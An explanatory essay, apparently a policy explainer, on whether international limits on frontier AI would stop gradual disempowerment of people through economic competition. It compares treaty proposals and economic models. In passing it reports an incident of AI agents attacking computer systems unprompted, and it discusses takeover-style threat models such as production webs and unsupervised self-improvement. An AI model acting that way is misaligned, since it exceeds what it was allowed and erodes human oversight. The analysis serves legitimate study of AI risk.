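# Would international limits on frontier AI stop gradual disempowerment through economic competition?

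## What is gradual disempowerment, and what is a limit on frontier AI?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence replaces people in running them. Firms, public offices and media companies hand AI systems one task after another, usually because AI does the work faster or for less money, until the people nominally in charge can no longer change the direction these institutions take. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Position* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, as a contrast to the abrupt takeovers that most writing on AI catastrophe describes.

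Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers, campaigners and, in late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies have proposed limits on it. Most of these limits would restrict how capable new systems may become, or how quickly, but would leave people largely free to use the systems that remain legal. Gradual disempowerment happens through the use of AI, so it is unclear whether limiting frontier AI would slow it much.

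### The argument in six claims

The case that Kulveit and colleagues make runs as follows.

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and human thought in order to function, and this dependence gives people a weight that nobody planned.
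3. When AI supplies the labour and the thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems interlock. Money buys political influence, which shapes the rules for making money, so a loss of influence in one place makes losses elsewhere more likely.
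6. If the losses pile up across all of them, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on institutions' unplanned dependence on people. A government that needs people to pay income tax, staff its offices and serve in its army has a reason to keep them reasonably content, regardless of its constitution. An employer that needs skilled workers has to offer terms they will accept. How much protection this dependence gives is hard to judge, because no modern society has gone without it. Replacing workers also weakens people's deliberate influence, because a household that loses its wages has less to spend, and firms have less reason to compete for its purchases.

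Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system involved does what its owner asks. Alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its designers intend, would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Disempowerment can be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence over society. Their incomes might rise every year while elections and consumer choices mattered less, and the economy would still look successful by the usual statistics. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, for instance because automated industries have outbid them for land and energy.

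Concern about gradual disempowerment predates the term. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a society "going out with a whimper". He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are measurable over a short period, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, but less good at pursuing what those measures stand for, such as real value to customers or actual safety. In his scenario, as institutions rely more on systems that optimize the measures, human reasoning becomes unable to compete with those systems and then unable to correct them. People do get richer for a while, so informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano expected that a state which restrained AI alone would fall behind economically and militarily, and this is the usual reason for wanting any restraint to be international.

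*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, came closer to the economic version. In one of its stories, companies adopt "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their own work. Firms that insist on human staff lose to cheaper automated rivals. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. By the time boards and regulators are sure that the web no longer serves people, everyone depends on it for basic needs. The handover continues partly because people never agree when or how much to slow the technology down. An international limit on frontier AI would be roughly that kind of agreement, which is a reason to expect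 it to help.

### Training, inference and three kinds of limit

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training: pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant. Engineers call the work that follows pretraining "post-training". Inference is running the finished model on tasks such as answering a letter or checking an invoice.

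Training and inference both use computation, which is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the total used to train a large model is a key factor in what the model can do, which makes it attractive to regulate. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs that reach 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). According to the draft, sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, would need almost two years to perform that many, and about a week to perform 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the proposed threshold.

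A **training cap** is a legal maximum on the computation that a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict figure. These figures range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and inference. A rule that counted inference could cover some ordinary use of a model, which a pure training cap never does.

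A **capability ceiling** is an agreed level of ability that AI systems may not exceed, however developers train them. It addresses a weakness of the cap, which is that better methods let a developer get more ability from the same computation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The ceiling would rise in steps, and the companies would need safeguards in place before each one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

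Any limit on frontier AI needs a way to measure whether a model exceeds it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A limit based on loss alone would therefore ignore much of the training that makes a text predictor useful for office work.

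**Pacing** means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, including whether a developer holds a model back when something looks wrong. A ceiling that rises whenever new safeguards are ready is in practice a form of pacing.

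Pacing also needs data, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures all describe activity inside an AI company, so a government that watched only them would not learn how much work banks, hospitals or ministries had handed over to AI.

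### One insurer under each limit

A hypothetical insurer receives a million claims a year and employs 400 people to settle them. It licenses a model from an AI developer. At first the model summarises files and drafts letters, while clerks make the decisions. Then the firm lets the model settle small claims alone, and later every claim that the customer does not dispute. The department shrinks to 40 people, who hear appeals. Each of these steps is an example of delegation, in which an AI system takes over a task or decision from a person.

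The insurer's computation is small compared with a training cap. Suppose the model uses 40 billion of its numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and processes 50,000 tokens per claim. A common approximation is two operations per number per token. That gives 4 × 10^15 FLOP for one claim and 4 × 10^21 for the whole year, less than half of the 10^22 at which the draft treaty would start monitoring a training run. The treaty's thresholds also count only training, so the insurer could handle a thousand times as many claims without getting closer to them.

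The firm might also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on old claim files. Training takes about six operations per token for each number in the model, more than inference does, so fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The draft treaty would ban post-training of existing models only above 10^23 FLOP, about four hundred times as much.

| What the insurer does | Training cap | Capability ceiling | Pacing |
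|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the licensed model on more claims | No effect | No effect if the model is under the ceiling | No effect |
| Lets the model decide without a clerk's review | No effect | No effect if the model is under the ceiling | No effect |
| Fine-tunes the model on old files | No effect below any limit on post-training | Applies only if the result exceeds the ceiling | Little or no effect |
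| Switches to a more capable successor | Blocks the switch if training the successor would exceed the cap | Blocks the switch if the successor would exceed the ceiling | Delays the switch |

Limits on frontier AI can help the clerks much only by preventing or delaying the switch to a successor model. Suppose the licensed model can handle claims for burst pipes and cracked windscreens but gets complicated injury claims wrong, and only a stronger model could handle those. A cap or a ceiling would then keep people working on injury claims, and pacing would keep them there longer than they would otherwise have stayed. How many jobs this protects depends on how much the permitted model can already do.

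### How much progress does the argument need?

Supporters of worldwide restraint often present it as protection against every kind of AI catastrophe, but the reasoning is simpler for a sudden takeover than for disempowerment by delegation. A system has to be very capable to seize power, so no takeover can happen if no country builds such a system. Delegation can disempower people with less capable systems. Each step requires only a system that does a particular job more cheaply than the person who holds it, and may require no further advance at the frontier.

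Some writers on limits accept that people would keep using AI under them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that nobody could feasibly stop people from running the many models whose weights (the numbers that make them up) are already openly available, and that governments could stop only large modifications. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, called stopping the deployment of AI a far harder problem than pausing the development of its capabilities. OpenAI says its proposed limits are meant to keep humans in control of the future, but they would act on how capable AI becomes. A society could comply with all of them and still let control pass to permitted systems, one department at a time.

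It is unclear how far that could go, because the original argument is ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements can undermine human influence without any single transformative advance. But they also assume that AI keeps improving until it outcompetes people in almost every function, from office work and decision-making to art and companionship. The word "incremental" means that each improvement is small, but doesn't specify how many the argument needs.

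In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds the same assumption of uninterrupted technical progress in all the gradual scenarios. He objects that they leave out the social conflict and organised resistance that could interrupt it. A binding international limit would be one such interruption. The production web scenario also depends on this assumption, since software and robots become able to do almost any human job before the web closes.

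If the argument for gradual disempowerment applies only when AI outcompetes people nearly everywhere, a low enough cap or ceiling would keep it from applying, while pacing would only delay it. But some of its claims don't depend on AI getting that far. The influence people have because they are needed shrinks with each function AI takes over, even if it never takes over the rest. A freeze at the frontier would determine where that loss levels off, but would not reverse it.

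Relative disempowerment could then advance far under a limit, because it requires only that people matter less than they did. Absolute disempowerment is harder to reach with frozen capabilities, because workers keep some bargaining power as long as farms, power stations and ministries cannot run without them.

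## What do the proposed agreements restrict, and what do they leave permitted?

Six proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover the range of proposed limits on frontier AI, from a draft treaty of fifteen articles to a statement a few lines long. All six mainly address the development of new systems, but a few also include terms on their use.

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* covers the treaty article by article. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence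 until 2040.

Two proposals come from the heads of AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps for slowing the improvement of AI. OpenAI proposed capability limits that rise as safeguards improve.

The other two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on the risks of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

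| Proposal | Training | Research | Capability level | Inference | Use by firms and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Bans runs above 10^24 FLOP; inspectors approve and watch runs above 10^22 | Bans or supervises work on stronger general AI, cheaper training and better chips | No superintelligence | Free for existing models, but large clusters of chips must be in monitored facilities | Free, except for deploying superintelligence |
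| AI Futures Project | Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress | Bans runaway self-improvement by AI | No superintelligence before 2040 | Continues on a vast scale | Limits on the production of robots |
| Amodei | Slower, with no fixed cap | A new model may not work on its successors during a waiting period | No fixed level; safeguards must keep up | No general limit | Free, apart from the waiting period for AI research |
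| OpenAI | Only as far as the capability limits require | Only as far as the capability limits require | Limits that rise once safeguards are in place | No limit in its two principles | No limit in its two principles |
| Aguirre | Cap at 10^27 FLOP | No general ban | No AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | Cap at 10^20 FLOP per second | Strict liability for harm done by the most advanced systems |
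| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No figure | Bans development of superintelligence | No superintelligence until the two conditions hold | No limit | No limit |

### Training and research

Under MIRI's draft, a developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first send a report with the code, the data and the expected amount of computation to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. The organisation can halt it partway if the results are alarming, and it can authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes. Developers don't need permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

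The ban on training starts well below the size of many models already in use. By 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Under the draft, nobody could train such a model again, though people could keep running the existing ones. MIRI's researchers set the threshold low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system, and because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

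Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is at the other end of the range. By public estimates, it would not have blocked any model trained by the end of 2025. The lower cap has the same legal form, but if governments had adopted it in 2024, it would have stopped the industry at roughly that year's level.

Better methods would quickly make either cap less effective. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 81 times as much. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

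For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training a model on scattered computers, and research into more efficient chips and how to make them. Governments would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. The drafters expect the rules to affect few people directly, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do this research.

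The restriction on chip research would also affect people who only run models. Better chips make inference cheaper, so a freeze on chip design would tend to keep up the cost of delegating work to AI. The restriction is meant to stop developers from escaping the training limits, not to set a price for inference, but it may be one of the few parts of the draft that would make delegation less attractive.

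Other terms make delegation to AI easier. The draft expressly permits research on narrow applications, including medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and its drafters want governments to encourage safe uses such as self-driving cars. A haulage firm could therefore replace its drivers with a system developed after the treaty came into force. This exemption makes sense if the danger is superintelligence, because a system that only drives lorries won't take over the world, but it doesn't protect the drivers from being replaced.

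Amodei's proposals leave most research alone and focus on research performed by AI. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. In his November 2026 follow-up essay, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

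Anthropic has already adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei would legally require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The waiting period could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

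These delays are short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate and supposed, as a test, that six more generations of models would lead to the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. The longer waits that Amodei proposes for the law would total between 360 and 540 days, if each wait delayed the next model by its full length. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The legal version might come close to that, but Anthropic's 84 days would not.

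### Ceilings on capability

OpenAI described its rising limit in two principles, one on the limits and one on the safeguards required before each increase. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, who quoted both on his website, took them to mean that there would be no limits. His criticism has some force, because a limit that always rises once a company has shown enough safeguards controls when the company may proceed but sets no final level. But progress could still stop for years if safeguards proved hard to develop.

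OpenAI has in mind pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, as the measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that all developers use it to compare their models. The loss is the average of −log *p* over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Improving the probability to one in eight lowers the perplexity to 8. Better prediction also allows better compression, which is why Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor of text.

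Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This limit is appealing because a company can calculate perplexity, whereas whether a model is "safe enough" is open to argument.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarised four difficulties that Pachocki himself had named. Perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare, perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and his co-authors added that developers could game the measure, noting that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, which would raise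 its perplexity but leave it almost as useful. They concluded that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other pacing proposals.

Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He wrote that a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. He still published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

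In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared open-weight models that had the same perplexity after pretraining but were released at different times, scoring them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At fixed perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

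If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take just under two years with perplexity frozen. The interval runs from about 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov is not sure the result would carry over, and he treats it as an upper bound on the slowdown. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably spend more on the methods that remained legal, including training models to carry out tasks. A perplexity limit could therefore direct investment towards abilities that employers want.

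Every ceiling in the table also permits AI that is as good as people at their jobs. MIRI's researchers define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a similar definition. A system that matched an average accountant would fall far short of that standard. OpenAI's limits concern how far AI may exceed people, so they would also permit AI that equals people.

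MIRI's researchers want to halt AI progress earlier than their treaty's name suggests, before anyone builds a system of general human ability that could automate AI research, because such a system might quickly lead to superintelligence. A halt at that point would leave some jobs that AI could not do. The exact capability limit would depend on when governments signed, since the draft preserves access to the AI applications in use at the time. Each year of negotiation would therefore result in better systems being permitted.

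### Restrictions on running and using AI

MIRI's proposed treaty deliberately leaves inference unrestricted. MIRI wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and it warns that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures" than controls on training. It accepts that governments would need such measures if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from training such a system.

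The proposed agreements would affect where models run. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. If they could not tell, the facility would have to close. A bank with a large data centre might have to move its computing elsewhere, but it could still use AI to approve loans and dismiss its loan officers, and inspectors would have no reason to check those dismissals.

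Aguirre would cap inference directly, at 10^20 FLOP per second, to prevent systems that think at enormous speed or scale. The hypothetical insurer described earlier used 4 × 10^21 FLOP to settle a million claims in a year, so a system running at Aguirre's limit could do the same work in 40 seconds. A cap this high would barely affect ordinary office work. A much lower cap might, but it would also restrict uses nobody considers dangerous, and Aguirre does not propose one.

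His liability rules have more to do with use. Developers and users of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Narrower or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules. This would give a firm a financial reason to choose a tool that helps its buyers over an AI agent that runs its purchasing department alone. The strength of that incentive depends on the expected damages, though. Liability covers injuries to identifiable victims, and a court may not recognise people's gradual loss of influence as an injury to anyone.

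Plan A includes limits on robot production as well as on AI progress, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. A limit on robots is unusual among these proposals. AI would need robots to replace people in warehouses, on building sites and in care homes, so limiting their number would constrain the delegation of physical work, but software can take over office jobs without them.

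Anthropic's waiting period also restricts a use of AI, although Amodei presents it as a speed limit on progress. During the 14 days, a frontier model may not do AI research on later models. The promise does not stop a hospital, a newspaper or a ministry from giving the same model any other work. A company can therefore write a rule about which jobs its AI may do, at least when the company is the one using it.

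Governments would have almost as much freedom as firms. MIRI's researchers list mass surveillance, propaganda and repression among the dangers of advanced AI, but their treaty doesn't forbid these uses of existing systems. In MIRI's summary, the path to adoption begins with a narrower promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This promise would restrict what states do to one another. A state could still replace its tax inspectors, judges or soldiers with permitted AI.

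### Which proposals have job loss in view?

Plan A gives the most explicit picture of employment. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode about it. Today, roughly six in ten American adults have a job. Under the agreement, the United States and China ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but AI still replaces most workers in the meantime.

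The scale of AI use in the scenario explains why. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a passage in which 60 million AI agents are running continuously at twenty times human speed by 2033. That is as much thinking time as 1.2 billion people could provide if they never slept, or about five billion people working 40-hour weeks, far more than the whole American workforce.

World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, and the average person's real wealth rises by a similar factor. The American government pays a citizen's dividend that reaches $1 million per person by 2035. The planners also want to spread the power of the technology widely and keep the changes reversible.

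The 8% figure comes from a scenario and depends on its assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how well the machines work. It is still informative because people who favour a strict international agreement produced it while describing what they regard as a good outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan is meant as a floor against which readers can judge other policies, such as a promise to retrain workers. In the scenario, America makes only good choices. If the scenario is right, even a successful slowdown would leave the great majority of people without the bargaining power that comes from a job, and they would need another source of influence.

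Job loss is a secondary concern for MIRI's researchers, who mainly worry that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. But they argue that a halt would also be effective against mass unemployment, and that people who don't worry about misalignment might support it for that reason. This is plausible for jobs that only future systems could do, but less convincing for jobs that existing systems can already do, because the treaty protects continued access to those systems.

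They also suggest that world leaders could make the end of the halt depend on progress with unemployment and the concentration of power. The basic conditions would concern safety, such as a field of alignment research with years of successful work. Adding a condition about employment would give governments a reason to deal with the social effects of AI before they allowed stronger systems, but it would not oblige them to protect any jobs in the meantime. If unemployment doubled during the halt because firms were using permitted models more fully, the halt would last longer, but no country would have broken the treaty.

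In his September essay, Amodei names serious economic disruption as one of the risks of AI, but two other developments persuaded him to call for pacing. These were the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. His three steps follow from those concerns. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also hopes pacing would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

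OpenAI's proposal sounds the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, since its stated aim is that people remain in control of the future. In it, Altman and Brockman also credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition can do these things, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also leads institutions to replace people even when nobody intends to give up control. Limits that allow competition below the ceiling would leave institutions under the same pressure to replace people.

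The two proposals connected with the Future of Life Institute address economic disempowerment more directly. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists human economic obsolescence and disempowerment among its concerns, along with loss of freedom and possible extinction, but it proposes no measures beyond its ban. Aguirre wants companies to build tools that help people instead of systems that replace them. His liability rules go somewhat further than the statement, but he also focuses on preventing the most powerful systems.

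### What has become policy?

By early December 2026 no government had adopted any of the six proposals as law, and no two countries had agreed to cap training or capability. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with limited information sharing between the United States and China. A reader of Plan A similarly objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028.

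The closest thing to an official agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight and added that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

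Parts of Amodei's plan have made some progress. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says that the accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could help when an AI system attacks a power grid, but not when a government replaces half of its civil service with AI, because there would be no incident to report.

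## Why would competing firms go on replacing people under a limit?

A firm that replaced its staff with permitted AI would break none of the proposed agreements, so a limit protects those jobs only if it makes replacing people less profitable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) name four pressures that push firms towards AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*: competition from rivals with lower costs, the ease of copying AI labour, lighter rules for AI than for workers, and falling investment in human skills.

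Competition can push a firm to automate even if it doesn't want to. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims at a third of the old cost, the others have to match its premiums or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect decisions about investment and suppliers, where a company that insists on close human oversight would be at a disadvantage. If a limit froze frontier AI, every insurer would have access to the same best model, but an insurer that used it more would still have lower costs.

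Copying makes the pressure to replace people stronger. Training one claims handler takes years. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of it day and night, without any of them counting towards a training cap.

Labour and tax rules also favour AI. Employing someone brings a minimum wage, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while a licensed model brings few comparable costs. Apart from Aguirre's liability rules, the proposed agreements place their new duties mainly on developers, so a firm choosing between a clerk and a model would still face this imbalance.

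When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop teaching and learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) collects early signs of this. In American payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. However, the European Central Bank attributes weak employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD thinks language models have played only a limited part in young people's difficulties in the job market.

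Existing skills can also fade. Before four Polish endoscopy centres began routinely using an AI detection system, their doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Three months later, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. The drop is large, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause.

A limit could do most to reduce this last pressure, which depends on expectations. If a law student believed that AI would stay at its present level for twenty years, she would know which legal skills were still worth learning, and a law firm would have a reason to teach them. They couldn't plan this way if the limit were going to rise as soon as safeguards improved.

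### The Layoff Trap

Self-interest may not stop firms from automating, even if automation destroys the incomes their customers live on. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which every firm foresees this damage and still automates too much.

N identical firms sell the same product. At the start, people do every task for a wage w. AI can do a task at cost c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each firm automates its easiest tasks first. Once it has automated a share α of its tasks, automating the next one costs kα in integration work, where k measures how hard integration is.

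Laid-off workers spend less. Suppose that workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product, and that someone who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through new work or benefits. Each displaced worker then removes demand of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from the sector. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that dismissed the worker loses only ℓ/N in sales. Its rivals lose the rest.

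Each firm goes on automating until moving the next task would cost as much as it gains:

kα = s − ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of demand:

kα = s − ℓ, so α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The excess is the difference between these two shares, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both lie between zero and one.

For illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the AI cost at 0.3 of the wage, λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3. With a wage of 1, automating a task saves 0.7 and reduces demand by 0.35. If there are ten firms and k is 1, each firm bears a tenth of that lost demand, so it automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% of its tasks. The joint optimum is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%, which is 31.5 percentage points lower.

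The joint optimum is the level of automation that maximises the firms' own profits, with no weight on workers. If all ten firms stopped there, at 35% of tasks, each would gain profit equal to 6.1% of a wage per task, averaged over all its tasks, compared with no automation. If one firm automated 66.5% while the others stayed at 35%, it would gain 11.1% and the others 5.0% each. If all ten automated 66.5%, each would gain only 1.2%, and workers' income would fall by almost half, compared with just under a quarter at the joint optimum.

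Foresight doesn't change a firm's decision, because its best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. The rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether it automates or not. Competition makes the excess larger. With these numbers, a monopolist would stop at 35%, two firms would each go to 52.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%.

### What a limit would alter in the model

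Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not discuss limits on frontier AI, so the scenarios below are not theirs. The scenarios apply their model's formulas to changes that could happen under a limit, and show the direction of each effect but not its size.

| Scenario | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| AI cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 86.5% | 55% | 31.5 |
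| Integration friction k falls from 1 to 0.8 | 83.1% | 43.8% | 39.4 |
| AI produces 20% more per task than a person | about 85% | 35% | about 50 |
| Permitted AI cannot do half of the tasks | 50% | 35% | 15 |

Running a model can get cheaper even when training doesn't advance. Engineers find more efficient ways to run existing models, and chip makers improve their chips unless the agreement forbids it, as MIRI's draft would. In the second row, cheaper AI leaves the excess unchanged because it raises actual automation and the joint optimum by the same amount. But the share of tasks left to people falls from 33.5% to 13.5%. That share matters more for disempowerment than the excess, which measures only how far firms automate beyond what serves their own interests.

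Integration also gets easier with practice. Software companies turn one customer's custom project into a standard product, and managers learn which tasks a model handles well. If k fell to 0.8 and the AI cost fell to 0.1, neither of which requires a new frontier model, the formula would give more than 100%, meaning firms would automate every task.

A limit also would not change the number of competitors or the demand lost with each job, and these determine how much of the damage a firm can ignore.

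A limit would restrain AI's productivity, however. When AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates more than its rivals can take some of their customers, which gives it another reason to automate. All the firms do the same, so their gains in market share cancel out. If demand from outside the sector equals one wage per task, as in the fourth row, a 20% advantage in output raises automation to about 85% without changing the joint optimum. If a limit held the advantage at 10%, automation would be about 77%.

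A limit could also leave AI unable to do some tasks. In the basic model, AI can do any task if the firm pays enough for integration. If permitted AI can't do half of the tasks at any price, firms automate the other half, which is still more than they would choose if they decided together. In this example, a limit would remove the excess automation only if permitted AI could do no more than 35% of the work. Most of the proposals would permit AI that can do far more.

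*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) gives a limit a larger role, provided it comes in time. In its model, a law office or design studio can rent AI by the request and stop paying when it has no orders, but it has to pay its staff even in slow months. Because staff can check and customise the work, the firm earns more from each extra customer with them, but it can cover the wages of a full team only if the market is large enough. The wages paid by all the local firms help make the market that large.

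In Banerjee and Wang's central example, all firms keep their teams if automation would displace less than about 36% of a team, and all automate if it would displace more than about 39%. Between these two thresholds, either outcome can sustain itself because each firm does what it expects the others to do.

A limit that froze AI below the lower threshold would therefore keep people in work without any rule about jobs. A later limit might not, because once better AI has led enough firms to automate, the shrinking market pushes the rest to follow. Banerjee and Wang note that this can continue "even after model quality stops changing". Nobody knows where the thresholds lie in a real economy. The calculated thresholds are illustrations, not estimates, and with other plausible inputs they fall near 19% or between 55% and 63%.

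### Remedies that leave the incentive in place

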